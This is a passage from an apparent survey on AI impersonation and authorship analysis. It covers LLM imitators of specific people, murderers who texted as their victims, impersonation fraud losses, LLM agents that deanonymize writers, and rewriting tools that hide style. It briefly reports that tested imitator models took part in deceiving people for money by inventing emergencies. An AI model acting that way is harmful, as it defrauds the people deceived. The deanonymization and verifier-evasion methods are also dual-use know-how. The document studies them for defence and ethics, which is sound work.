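People who know the supposed author are better than strangers at recognizing an imitation. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitators from the same small language model. The volunteer and the imitators answered 60 questions, and readers ranked the answers by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years put the real answer first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred an imitator that looked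 up old messages but had no training on the volunteer's style.

One question was whether big or small cities appealed more. The volunteer chose big cities, while the strangers' favourite imitator leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted to "slow down". Strangers may reward whatever sounds like a sensible, rounded person, which would also help explain Herbold and colleagues' result. With one volunteer and twelve readers, the study can't show how much friends and strangers usually differ.

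Acquaintances make many mistakes too. *IMPersona* describes three-minute chats in which 114 people talked with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The best model passed as the person 44% of the time, but the real people passed only 71% of the time. A verdict of "human" was therefore only 1.6 times as likely for the real person as for the best model, and a verdict of "AI" only 1.9 times as likely for the model as for the real person. With likelihood ratios this low, either verdict is weak evidence of who was chatting.

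Those participants also knew that they might be talking to a machine, and they learned after every chat whether they had been. The recipient of a fraudulent message has had no such warning or practice. The best way to expose the models was to ask about current events or the participant's location. Asking directly whether they were AI didn't work. A current model with web access could answer questions about the news, but it would still lack the participant's location. All the tested models eventually took part in scenarios that involved deceiving somebody for money, such as by inventing an emergency.

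How much a language model adds to impersonation depends on how well people can already do it. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) first tested human impostors, using groups of three people who knew one another. In a ten-minute text chat, one person questioned the other two, knowing that one was a particular friend and the other was pretending to be that friend. The questioners identified the friend correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that guessing could easily produce. Their confidence averaged 72% when they were wrong and 86% when they were right.

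The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of 434,085 messages to build an imitator of one of the paper's authors. His friends and colleagues chose him over the imitator in 13 of 20 rounds. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose the imitator over a friend who was pretending to be him. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

Friends may still be able to recognize each other's writing despite these near-chance scores. In the human games, the real friend typed only about 160 words, in about 23 messages of seven words each, which is less than most verifiers need. The rules also banned personal questions unrelated to the set topic, because a question about last year's birthday present would have made the game trivial. The human games do suggest that an impostor who knows the person may not need a language model.

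The models in all four experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably fool readers more often.

### Messages from a victim's phone

Several murderers who impersonated their victims had the advantage of knowing them well. Danielle Jones disappeared in Britain on 18 June 2001, and within hours somebody sent two text messages from her phone. The police suspected her uncle, Stuart Campbell. As Grant recounts in *Txt 4n6*, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard showed that Danielle was unlikely to have written the messages. This evidence helped convict Campbell of her murder in December 2002.

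Jenny Nicholl disappeared in June 2005. Coulthard again concluded that she probably hadn't written the last texts from her phone. He thought only a few people could have written them, including her lover, David Hodgson. That is a much weaker claim than naming Hodgson as the author, but it could still add to the other evidence. A court convicted Hodgson of murder in February 2008. A year later, according to Zeng and Nini, Christopher Birks killed his wife Amanda and used her phone to text himself and some of her friends.

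Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then impersonated her in messages to her family and friends for almost three years, according to Zeng and Nini. Debbie used many semicolons in her emails, while Jamie used few. Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, explain that the disputed emails contained even more semicolons than Debbie's own, which at first made the evidence hard to interpret. When the analysts looked at how the semicolons were used grammatically, they found that Jamie had imitated Debbie's frequent use of them but kept his own grammatical pattern.

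Suppose one writer puts semicolons only between full sentences ("The hotel was full; we slept on the beach") and another puts them before afterthoughts ("We slept on the beach; lovely"). A program that only counts semicolons can't distinguish the two habits, but one that records the words around each semicolon might. LambdaG does something close to this by scoring punctuation in the context of what comes before it.

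Like Starbuck, language models can overuse conspicuous habits when they imitate someone. In Sawant's test, imitations written from a style profile had more of the traits listed in the profile than the bloggers' own posts did. Copying what is easy to notice tends to produce a caricature, which may persuade a recipient who notices the same things.

An analyst who already suspects the husband may see his writing habits even where they are absent. *The Starbuck Case* (Grant and Grieve, 2022) describes how the two linguists took separate roles in the analysis to limit this bias.

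The impostors in these cases controlled the victims' phones or accounts, so the recipients had a reason to trust the messages before reading them. The cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because the deception failed, and an impersonation that nobody questioned would leave no record. Grant examined all 186 phones that one English police force seized during three months in 2007. In 12 cases, there was some suspicion that the owner had not sent all the messages, and the police didn't consult a linguist about any of them.

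### What recent frauds relied on

In 2023 the European police agency Europol warned that criminals could use language models for fraud and phishing. Gupta and Ishihara note that the warning specifically mentioned imitating the style of particular individuals or groups. Official records since then show many cases of impersonation, but mostly by other means.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that, since April, people had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The senders built rapport with their targets, mostly current or former officials and their contacts, and then tried to get into their personal accounts. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced such activity back to 2023 and added that the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. The senders moved the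 conversation to an encrypted app, where they might discuss current events or US policy, propose a meeting, or ask for personal documents or a wire transfer, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025).

These accounts describe the use of a claimed name, a cloned voice and generated text. It is unclear whether anyone also imitated an official's writing style, partly because the first warning gave few details, as CyberScoop noted at the time. Many targets would have had nothing to compare the messages with, because they had never received a text from the official. Style should matter more to the relatives and acquaintances.

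Another campaign used stolen accounts. FBI and CISA (2026) warned that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of individual accounts on messaging apps. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.) The hackers could read the owners' messages and contact lists, and send messages as them. A stolen account provides the false identity, as the phones did in the murder cases. It also contains samples of how the owner writes to each contact, so imitating their style would now take little extra work.

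Most of the money lost to impersonation fraud is lost through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager, colleague or supplier to get a company to pay the wrong account. The table shows the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025, the latest full year.

| Category | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion |
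| Fraud with a reported AI element, all types | $893 million |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |
| Business email compromise with a confirmed AI element | Over $30 million |

The total comes from SecurityWeek and the government impersonation figure from the FBI. CyberScoop reports the losses from business email compromise and says most of the money went by wire transfer. The AI figure, from 22,364 complaints, comes from the report's first section on AI, which Infosecurity Magazine describes in *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The last figure is less certain because it comes third-hand from TrendFlows, a website that credits the law firm Alston & Bird.

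By these figures, about 4% of all losses reportedly involved AI, but only 1% of those from business email compromise did. The true shares are probably higher, because complaints include only what the victim or an investigator noticed, and a cloned voice is easier to notice afterwards than a well-written email. None of the categories separates imitating a person's style from other uses of AI, such as writing fluent English for someone who can't.

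Europol was therefore right that criminals would use AI for fraud, but these records don't show whether its more specific warning about personal style was correct. Criminals have probably done little imitation so far, partly because they have rarely needed to. A short email about an overdue invoice contains hardly any personal style, and its recipient may never have noticed how the supplier writes.

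### Writing style as a fraud alarm

An email system can check for changes in writing style that people overlook. It can build a profile from each sender's past messages, run a verifier on every new one, and warn the recipient if the style doesn't fit. A message from a stolen account passes other security checks, such as those on the sender's address and the message's route, because the account is genuine, so style is one of the few things that could still reveal the intruder.

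The difficulty is that fraud is rare. If $b$ is the share of messages that are fraudulent, $s$ the share of frauds that set off the alarm and $f$ the share of genuine messages that do, then the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a company receives a million messages a month, ten of them from impostors who write in their own style. Suppose also that its verifier performs as LUAR did on Amazon reviews, using the same bell curves as before. Of the million messages, 2,000 ask for a payment or give new bank details, including all ten frauds. The rows show what happens as the company makes the alarm less sensitive.

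| Share of genuine messages flagged | Frauds caught, out of 10 | False alarms, all messages checked | False alarms, only payment messages checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9.3 | 170,000 | 340 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 1,000 | 2 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one alarm in 1,800 is real when the system checks every message, and employees would soon learn to ignore it. Checking only the payment messages raises this to about one in five, because fraud is 500 times as common among them. That is enough to justify a phone call after each alarm, but the system still misses nearly half of the frauds.

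These figures are optimistic for email, because the reviews were about 700 words long and most emails are much shorter. Malik and Awan also found that writing assistants remove much of the personal style that LUAR relies on. An employee who starts using an assistant would tend to look like an impostor, and if the company relaxes the threshold to stop the false alarms, real impostors will pass more easily. Prompted imitation may be the smaller problem, because LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more easily than it rejected ordinary texts by other people.

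The odds of impersonation are very different in a police investigation than in a company's mail as a whole. In Grant's survey, somebody already doubted who had sent messages from 12 of the 186 phones, or about one in 16. Those doubts don't prove impersonation, but a style test that would be useless on all of a company's mail may be worth running on messages from those 12 phones.

### Framing and denial

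Someone might also imitate another person's style to deceive the analyst, for example by writing a threat or a confession to frame that person. Gupta and Ishihara warn that the public may blame people for statements they never made.

The usual likelihood ratio doesn't account for imitation, because it compares the suspect with other people who write in their own style. At LUAR's threshold, about 83% of pairs by the same person match, as do about 7% of pairs by different people, so a match is about 12 times as likely if the suspect wrote the text. If the alternative is that somebody used Gemini 3 Pro to imitate the suspect, the 7% becomes 32.5%, and the ratio falls to roughly 2.6. For the other models in Gupta and Ishihara's test, which succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, the ratio is at least 33. A court would therefore need to know who had samples of the suspect's writing, which tools they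 could use, and whether they had a motive to frame anyone, none of which an analyst can learn from the distance between two texts.

The same doubt helps people who did write the message, since anyone can now claim that a machine copied their style. Traces of machine writing don't prove this claim, because the accused may have written the message with an AI assistant. A lack of traces doesn't disprove it either, because fine-tuned imitations can escape a detector. The denial is more plausible if someone else could have accessed the account and had enough of the person's writing to train or prompt a model.

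Courts dealt with disputed messages well before language models existed. Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg for a large share of Facebook, relying on a contract and on emails that he said the two had exchanged. En clair's *Case notes* (2018) describes both the linguistic evidence and the forensic analysis of computers in the case. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2014 after a finding that the contract was fabricated.

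Judges have sometimes been sceptical of stylometry for reasons unrelated to imitation. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant discusses a 2013 dispute over a will in which the judge criticized and then dismissed a heavily computational analysis, partly, Grant thinks, because no one had explained how the program reached its result. An expert who relied on LUAR would have the same problem, whereas one who used LambdaG could at least show which words produced the score. Grant also argues that experts should test their methods on texts like those in the case, which are often very short messages. By the same reasoning, if one side alleges imitation, the test should include imitations.

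Pressure from investigators can also distort an analysis. Grant recalls a call in 2004 from anti-terrorism police, who said they would have to release a dangerous suspect within forty hours unless somebody could prove he had written a certain document. Grant now thinks his decisions compromised the analysis before it began.

The person responsible for a text is sometimes not the person who wrote it. In 2014 an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the award on several grounds, including a stylometric analysis that attributed more than half of its sections to the tribunal's assistant. A lower court overturned the award, but the Hague Court of Appeal reinstated it in 2020. The appeal judges assumed that the assistant had done some drafting, but held that what counted was the arbitrators' decision to take responsibility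 for the text. (Grant, the source of this account, was one of the experts who criticized the stylometric analysis.) A court might well reason similarly about a manager who read a model's draft and sent it, in which case the model's authorship would be no defence.

### Evidence outside the text

Better imitation of a person's writing doesn't weaken evidence from outside the text, such as account records, signed messages and confirmation through another channel. Each of these can still fail for other reasons.

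Records show which account or device sent a message and when, and can immediately reveal a lookalike address. They are less helpful when the impostor has the victim's phone, but a phone also leaves a record of its locations and calls. Police can compare where the phone was when it sent a message with what they know about the suspect's movements.

A digital signature ties a message to a secret key. The sender's device uses the key to compute a number from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A signature protects the key's holder from being framed by anyone who lacks the key, and makes it harder for the holder to deny writing a signed message. But it proves only that somebody used the key, which a thief with an unlocked phone can usually do.

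A recipient can confirm a message through another channel in a few minutes. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Joint Advisory* (2025) recommends using a channel the recipient has already confirmed, which rules out a phone number given in the suspicious message. It also advises being suspicious of urgent requests, especially those involving money. This is good advice even when the message is well written, because a fraudster can hardly avoid making the request.

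A personal question can serve the same purpose. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* recounts how a Ferrari executive stopped a voice-cloning attack by asking one. The answer should be something the two people have never written down, because an intruder in a messaging account, or a model, can search years of conversation. Even then, the question won't stop an impostor who was close to the victim. Jamie Starbuck could probably have answered many questions about Debbie's life by email, but he couldn't have taken a phone call in her voice. Voice cloning has made a phone call a weaker test, so it now matters more who places the call, and to which number.

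## What hiding style does for anonymous writers

Stylistic evidence that exposes an impostor can also expose someone with a good reason to stay anonymous. A whistleblower who is identified may lose their job, and a dissident may go to prison. A patient may want advice about an illness without relatives or an insurer finding out. Students may not know they are at risk, because their university shares their forum posts with researchers.

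An adversary needs writing with names attached to identify any of these people by style. An employer has plenty in its email archive, and usually a short list of suspects. Someone who receives a student dataset would need other posts by the same students, with their names attached. Identifying a writer from the facts in a text requires only some record of who did what. For many people, a staff page or a LinkedIn profile is enough.

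### Stylometry with a language model

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent, a program in which a language model (here GPT-4.1, from 2025) plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search. The agent describes each text by twelve features, such as sentence length and the share of words used only once, then gives these to the model and prompts it to estimate how likely it is that two texts have the same author.

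In the targeted test, the adversary suspects a particular journalist, who wrote half of the test articles. The agent's F1 score was 0.674 with ten samples of the journalist's work and 0.827 with 500. A program that attributed every article to the suspect would score 0.67 on the usual definition of F1, so ten samples were of little use. With ten suspects to tell apart, the score fell to 0.363.

In the open test, the adversary has no suspect. Using web search and its own knowledge, the agent included the true author in a list of 20 candidates for only 1.2% of articles, and it never identified the author of any article. When it also had a database of articles collected in advance, its list included the author 78.1% of the time, and its final top three included the author 15.6% of the time. Collecting articles in advance may matter less now, since the newer models that Desai and colleagues tested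 could name some authors from memory.

The agent can also explain which features identified an author, and a model can use that explanation to rewrite the article. Guided rewriting lowered the targeted score from 0.827 to 0.561 and the open one from 15.6% to 1.2%, while an ordinary paraphrase lowered them to 0.762 and 3.5%. But the same agent guided the rewriting and judged the result, so the defence may work less well against other software, as Mutant-X did. Zhang and Zhang compared embeddings to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but this method can miss a changed fact.

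### Matching people by what they say

The larger advance in identifying anonymous writers has come from programs that analyze content. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) points out that older methods of linking anonymous records to people needed expertise and custom engineering for each task. Language models remove much of that work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarize each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then named 67% of the users correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

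They also built a pipeline for searching large collections. A model summarizes what each account reveals, and an embedding search finds the most similar summaries. A stronger model then compares the best candidates and gives a confidence score, so the adversary can ignore doubtful matches. The pipeline searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found the matching account for 45.1% of the profiles. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1%.

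The pipeline compares summaries written by a model, so most of the original style is gone before matching starts. Its success depends on how much a person reveals. In a test on film discussions, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles and tried to match them, while keeping 90% of their proposed matches correct. They correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

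These success rates probably overstate how often people who are trying to hide would be identified. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't being careful, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. On the other hand, the models date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones are stronger.

Most of these tests also used only accounts whose author was among the candidates. When few accounts have such a match, wrong links can outnumber right ones. Suppose that, among accounts with a match, a program links 40% to the right person and 2% to the wrong one, and that it also links 1% of the accounts without a match to someone. Its precision, the share of reported links that are right, is 95% if every account has a match, but only 28% if one in 100 does.

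Lermen and colleagues report that they could still identify at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. This claim is weaker than it sounds because they tested about 5,000 accounts without a match, and precision reaches 90% only if the program wrongly matched none of them. If it wrongly matched one such account in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. Searching a whole platform for a few dissidents could therefore produce mostly false accusations, and a government might still act on them.

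### Details that remain after the style is gone

This invented post continues the earlier example about private flights: "so my boss charged the company for private flights AGAIN, thats 3 times since i moved over from the Leeds office in march. guess who gets to process the claims on the late shift lol". A model might rewrite it as "My manager has billed the company for private flights three times since I transferred from the Leeds office in March. I process expense claims on the late shift."

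With the spelling, the capitals and the joke gone, a verifier would have little evidence of who wrote the text. But the company can still search its staff records for the writer.

| Detail in the post | Employees who still fit |
|---|---|
| Works for the company | 4,000 |
| Processes expense claims | 60 |
| Transferred from Leeds | 5 |
| Did so in March | 2 |
| Works the late shift | 1 |

The transfer from Leeds alone reduces 60 suspects to 5, a factor of 12. It is about as informative as a match at LUAR's threshold, which has a likelihood ratio of about 12. A paraphrase that perfectly removed the writer's style but kept this detail would still narrow the suspects to 5.

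Timing can narrow the search in the same way. If the post appeared an hour after the late shift ended, on the day the third claim arrived, the company could check who had opened the claim. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of mobile phone records in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people.

The details that make an allegation credible often also identify its source. If the writer says only that "a manager has repeatedly billed the company for private flights", far more people could have written it, but a journalist can no longer tell how the writer knows, and an investigator has less to check.

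*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that content alone can identify someone. Wen and Li collected public information about 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum, then had a language model write an interview with each person about their work, with direct identifiers implied or redacted. The model wrote all the answers, so the transcripts did not contain the people's own style. The five most accurate model configurations still named 47% to 48% of the people when they could search the web. Without web access, three models with downloadable weights named 15% to 28%.

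Wen and Li then tested several ways of protecting 143 of the transcripts. They chose only transcripts that at least one model had identified, so the starting rates are higher than for the whole collection. The averages cover 12 configurations, some weak.

| Protection | Average share identified | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Automatic masking of names and places | 62.0% | 85.3% |
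| Masking, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The paraphrase helped even though there was no personal style to remove. It probably blurred distinctive phrases that would have made good search terms. It changed only 1.5% of the characters, so a more thorough rewrite might protect more but also lose more detail.

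Adding false details worked slightly better on average, but some models flagged the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. A researcher might accept a few false details in a shared transcript, but one invented fact could discredit a whistleblower's whole complaint. False details can also lead an adversary to an innocent person.

The people in this test had publicized themselves, so the rates don't apply to the general population. But an employer often has more complete records of its staff than the web does.

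Other tools rewrite the content and try to limit how much information is lost. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a program called AURA, in which a model repeatedly guesses facts about the writer and rewrites the text to prevent those guesses. AURA then picks the final version that reveals least, and considers lost information only to break ties. *GRASP* (2026) describes training a small model to rewrite a text, guess private facts from it and judge how useful it remains. No such program can determine whether the transfer from Leeds is worth mentioning, because that depends on whom the writer fears and what the reader needs to know.

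### Rewriting a whole account

A writer who posts frequently leaves a growing sample of their style, even when the content reveals little about them. Most rewriting tools treat each post separately, so a faint habit that survives in every post becomes easier to detect as the posts accumulate. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* presents AAST, a method that chooses the rewrites for an account together.

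AAST first condenses each post into a plainer summary, from which a language model writes four new versions. It discards the two that are closest in style to the original. To choose between the others, it puts each into a group of the user's rewritten posts and calculates

$$L = 0.6\,s_{\text{own}} - 0.4\,s_{\text{others}}$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the group's similarity to a second group by the same user, and $s_{\text{others}}$ is its average similarity to the eight nearest groups by other users. A low value means that the account looks less like itself and more like its neighbours. When two versions score almost equally, AAST picks the one that shares fewer character sequences with the user's other group.

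The researchers tested this on 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship. The adversary received one group of a user's posts and had to find the other. The table shows how often the adversary ranked the right account in its top eight, which random guessing would achieve 3.2% of the time. The AAST figures are for the version that uses the language model Phi-4.

| Attacker and text | 1 post per group | 8 posts | 16 posts |
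|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR, original posts | 45.6% | 100% | 100% |
| LUAR, JAMDEC | 8.4% | 41.6% | 74.8% |
| LUAR, AAST | 3.6% | 31.8% | 60.7% |
| Character and word counts, original posts | 28.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Character and word counts, JAMDEC | 5.6% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Character and word counts, AAST | 6.4% | 15.6% | 22.4% |

AAST uses LUAR to choose its rewrites, so the last three rows are the fairer test. AAST was also best in those rows with eight or more posts. It slows the loss of anonymity but doesn't stop it. With 16 posts per group, LUAR still ranked the right account in its top eight more than half the time.

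In this test, the adversary compared rewritten posts with other rewritten posts. Someone trying to link two protected accounts would do the same, but an employer would compare the posts with genuine emails. In a second test, closer to the employer's situation, AAST rewrote journalists' tweets or articles, and the adversary compared them with the same journalists' genuine writing in the other genre. With 500 candidates, the right journalist was in the adversary's top eight for 5.0% to 7.5% of the texts when AAST used the language model Mistral-Small, and for 7.3% to 14.7% with two older methods. Neither test included an adversary that reads a user's history for facts, like the one Lermen and colleagues built.

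The rewrites were fluent, but they scored only 55 to 73 out of 100 on an automatic test of whether they kept the original meaning. About one in six also switched between positive and negative in tone. Someone who rewrote a question about debt could well get the wrong answer. AAST is quicker than the older methods, but it works best when it can choose many posts at once, and someone who posts every few days can't go back and change what others have already copied.

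Another risk, which the researchers acknowledge, is that an adversary may attribute the posts to one of the neighbours the account was made to resemble. On a large forum, suspicion is spread over many people, but in a small workplace it might fall on one colleague.

### Rewriting towards a group style

University researchers need realistic student writing, but ethics boards often forbid its release even with the names removed. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to keep the style of a group while hiding the individual writer.

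SEAMS sorts forum posts into groups by style. It reduces each post to a list of its points and a template of its structure. It then takes 20 posts in a similar style from the same group and divides them into five sets, so that no student's posts appear in more than one set. A language model writes one version of the post from each set. SEAMS averages the style of the five versions, adds a little random noise to that average, and keeps the version closest to the result.

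Li and colleagues tested three attackers: LUAR, another style embedding and a classifier that uses measured features. Each attacker used other posts by every student to rank all the students as possible authors. Its score was the average of 1 divided by the true author's rank, so first place counted as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. Li and colleagues then divided this average by the score expected from guessing. Rewriting lowered the score of LUAR, the strongest attacker, from 70 to 35 times chance on posts from a large university, and from 200 to 88 times chance on posts from Stanford's online courses.

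With 6,231 candidates at the university, those multiples correspond to average scores of roughly 0.11 and 0.05. Most students would be hard to find in either case, but an attacker would still do far better than chance.

A harder version of the test limited the candidates to students in the same style group and added a search program that compares meaning. The table gives results as multiples of chance.

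| Posts | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Meaning search, original | Meaning search, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University forum | 8.8 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Stanford courses | 13.3 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Stack Exchange, a public question site | 12.5 | 7.3 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Rewriting barely affected the search by meaning. Students tend to post about the courses they take, and a faithful rewrite keeps the topic. After rewriting, meaning was a better clue to authorship than style in all three collections.

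The rewrites stayed useful for research, since classifiers trained on them scored at most 1.8 points lower than those trained on the original posts. A simpler paraphrasing method hid the university students better, with attribution at 21 times chance rather than 35, but lost much of their informal manner. In 67% to 71% of comparisons, human judges said SEAMS's versions sounded more like the original author than those of three other methods. That resemblance is useful for studying how students write, but an anonymous writer would want to sound less like themselves.

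SEAMS takes about 21.6 seconds per post, so the university's 10,074 posts would need around 60 hours on the same machines. It doesn't remove personal details, so the institution has to do that separately, and it offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

### When hiding style is worthwhile

The value of hiding style depends on how many people the facts have already ruled out. Suppose the facts leave some number of equally likely suspects, and a verifier then matches the post to its real author with a likelihood ratio of 12.

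| Suspects left by the facts | Probability for the real author, style hidden | Probability after a style match |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding a writer's style matters most when only a handful of people could have written the text. It might leave an employer too unsure to dismiss anyone, but it won't protect the writer from an employer willing to punish every suspect. With thousands of suspects, one match of this strength proves little, but stronger evidence, such as a long series of posts, could still point to one person.

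Rewriting is most useful for opinions and for facts that many people know, such as a complaint about pay across a whole company. It can also make it harder to connect an anonymous account with a named one on a different subject. It often defeats authorship verifiers that are not prepared for it, and it removes pet phrases and misspellings that a colleague might recognize. It does not change network addresses, access logs or the data stored in an attached document. A writer who believes the rewrite has made them anonymous may also feel safe including a detail they would otherwise have left out.

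### What the model provider learns

A writer who uses an online model to hide their style gives the provider the original text, often under a named account. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a lawsuit could require the company to produce users' conversations. If a whistleblower's employer goes to court, those conversations could be the best evidence of who wrote the text.

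Some companies offer to forward prompts without the user's name or network address. Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could still recognize its former customers. They used embeddings to match new conversations with older ones from users the provider already knew. They counted a user as identified if the method correctly linked at least one of that user's conversations, and set the threshold so that the method wrongly recognized 10% of unknown users.

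The program identified 50% to 75% of coding assistant users, though the test included only about 30. It identified up to 10% of general chatbot users, in groups of roughly 500 to 1,500. The typical conversation had only about 50 words from the user. Rewriting the style with StyleRemix, or masking identifiers and removing emoji and catchphrases, made almost no difference. The experiment simulated what a provider could do and isn't evidence that any provider does it.

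The forwarding company can also read the prompts, so the user has to trust it. Running a model locally avoids both problems. The language models that AAST uses have downloadable weights, and a small model can already change a style substantially. SEAMS does its main rewriting on local machines but sends posts to GPT-5-mini to prepare the templates, a step the university's ethics board permitted. A local model still leaves the original text on the writer's device, which may be a laptop that belongs to their employer.

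## Whether to publish, release or restrict such tools

The dual-use question for authorship tools is how to get the protective uses without the harmful ones when the same program serves both. A rewrite that protects a whistleblower would also protect a colleague who sends anonymous threats, and a verifier could expose either of them. The program receives only texts, which don't show whether the author deserves to be found, so any gain in accuracy helps both police and persecutors.

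Employers and governments hold large collections of writing by named people, while hiding a style takes only a laptop and a small language model. Better attribution should therefore mostly help institutions, including courts, and better rewriting should mostly help individuals, including fraudsters. This is an inference from what the tools require, not a measured effect.

### From old texts to GPT-2

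Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, give stylometry as an example of dual use. It can show where a historic text came from, as Mosteller and Wallace did with the *Federalist Papers*, but it can also endanger political dissenters who write anonymously. When they searched the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic", they found three results, one of them a book review. They suggest that researchers had felt little need to discuss ethics because, before social media, they mostly studied novels and news reports, whose authors the research could hardly affect.

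Hovy and Spruit thought that individual researchers could do little about dual use and that the whole field had to act together. They also proposed asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer when a program guesses personal traits from text. For attribution it often would be, since it can get an innocent employee fired. By that test, a program that can decline to name anyone is safer to release than one that always picks a candidate.

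The best-known attempt to restrict a text generator began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. Its reasons included impersonation in email, fake news and automated abuse on social media. It then released the larger versions one at a time over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the delay. Four outside organisations studied misuse, bias and detection, some with access to the model under legal agreements. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no clear sign that anyone had acted on it. Most of them seemed to lack the skill, and the discussion had declined by May.

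Forum monitoring is a poor test of the concern about email impersonation, because a successful impersonation happens in private. Solaiman and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring could miss governments and sophisticated criminals. No one had measured the risk directly either until Jones, Nurse and Li tested GPT-2's imitations in 2022.

Secrecy also did not last long. Students at two universities rebuilt GPT-2 independently. One decided against publishing the result, but another group released a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that withholding the largest version would not stop a motivated person. A staged release can also fail through a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service, and somebody leaked the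 model 12 days later.

A delay is useful only if people spend the time preparing. Researchers used the delay in GPT-2's release to build better detectors. OpenAI released one that recognized the largest model's output about 95% of the time, and acknowledged that the detector was also dual-use, because anyone trying to evade detection could practise against it.

### What researchers say and do

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent. The definition excludes accidental harms, such as a translation program that reproduces gender stereotypes, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

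Their account of harm is hard to apply to authorship tools. They distinguish violence from sanctions, which they describe as violence that those in power regard as justified, and they count only violence as harm. Read literally, this would mean that imprisoning a dissident under a law against criticizing the government is not harm. They probably don't intend that, since they also ask researchers to consider government surveillance. But it shows that whether an identification counts as harmful can depend heavily on who decides if it is legitimate.

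Kaffee and colleagues also surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who finished the questionnaire, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The most common precaution was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, which hardly helps someone who already studies authorship. Almost all the respondents were in Europe or North America, and people interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire.

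Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to develop a checklist of eight questions. Five concern the product: its intended use, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three ask whether the researchers sought help in limiting misuse, had relevant training and got approval from an ethics board. An accurate verifier could be used for surveillance, military purposes and oppression, and a good imitator could be used for manipulation. Almost any competent tool in this field raises at least one of these concerns, so the checklist, which they present as a starting point, can start a discussion but can't settle which tools to release.

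*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined 80 papers on attacks against language software and found that none discussed dual use or reported coordinated disclosure, in which researchers warn whoever can fix a weakness before they publish it. Some work on authorship does consider misuse. *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024), which presents a collection of academic papers for training attribution software, warns that such software could unmask whistleblowers. The collection exposes nobody, since all the papers carry their authors' names, but a model trained on it might also work on anonymous writing.

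### The case for publishing an attack

Alperin and colleagues, who used language models to defeat an authorship verifier, defend publication in a short ethics statement. Their argument has four steps:

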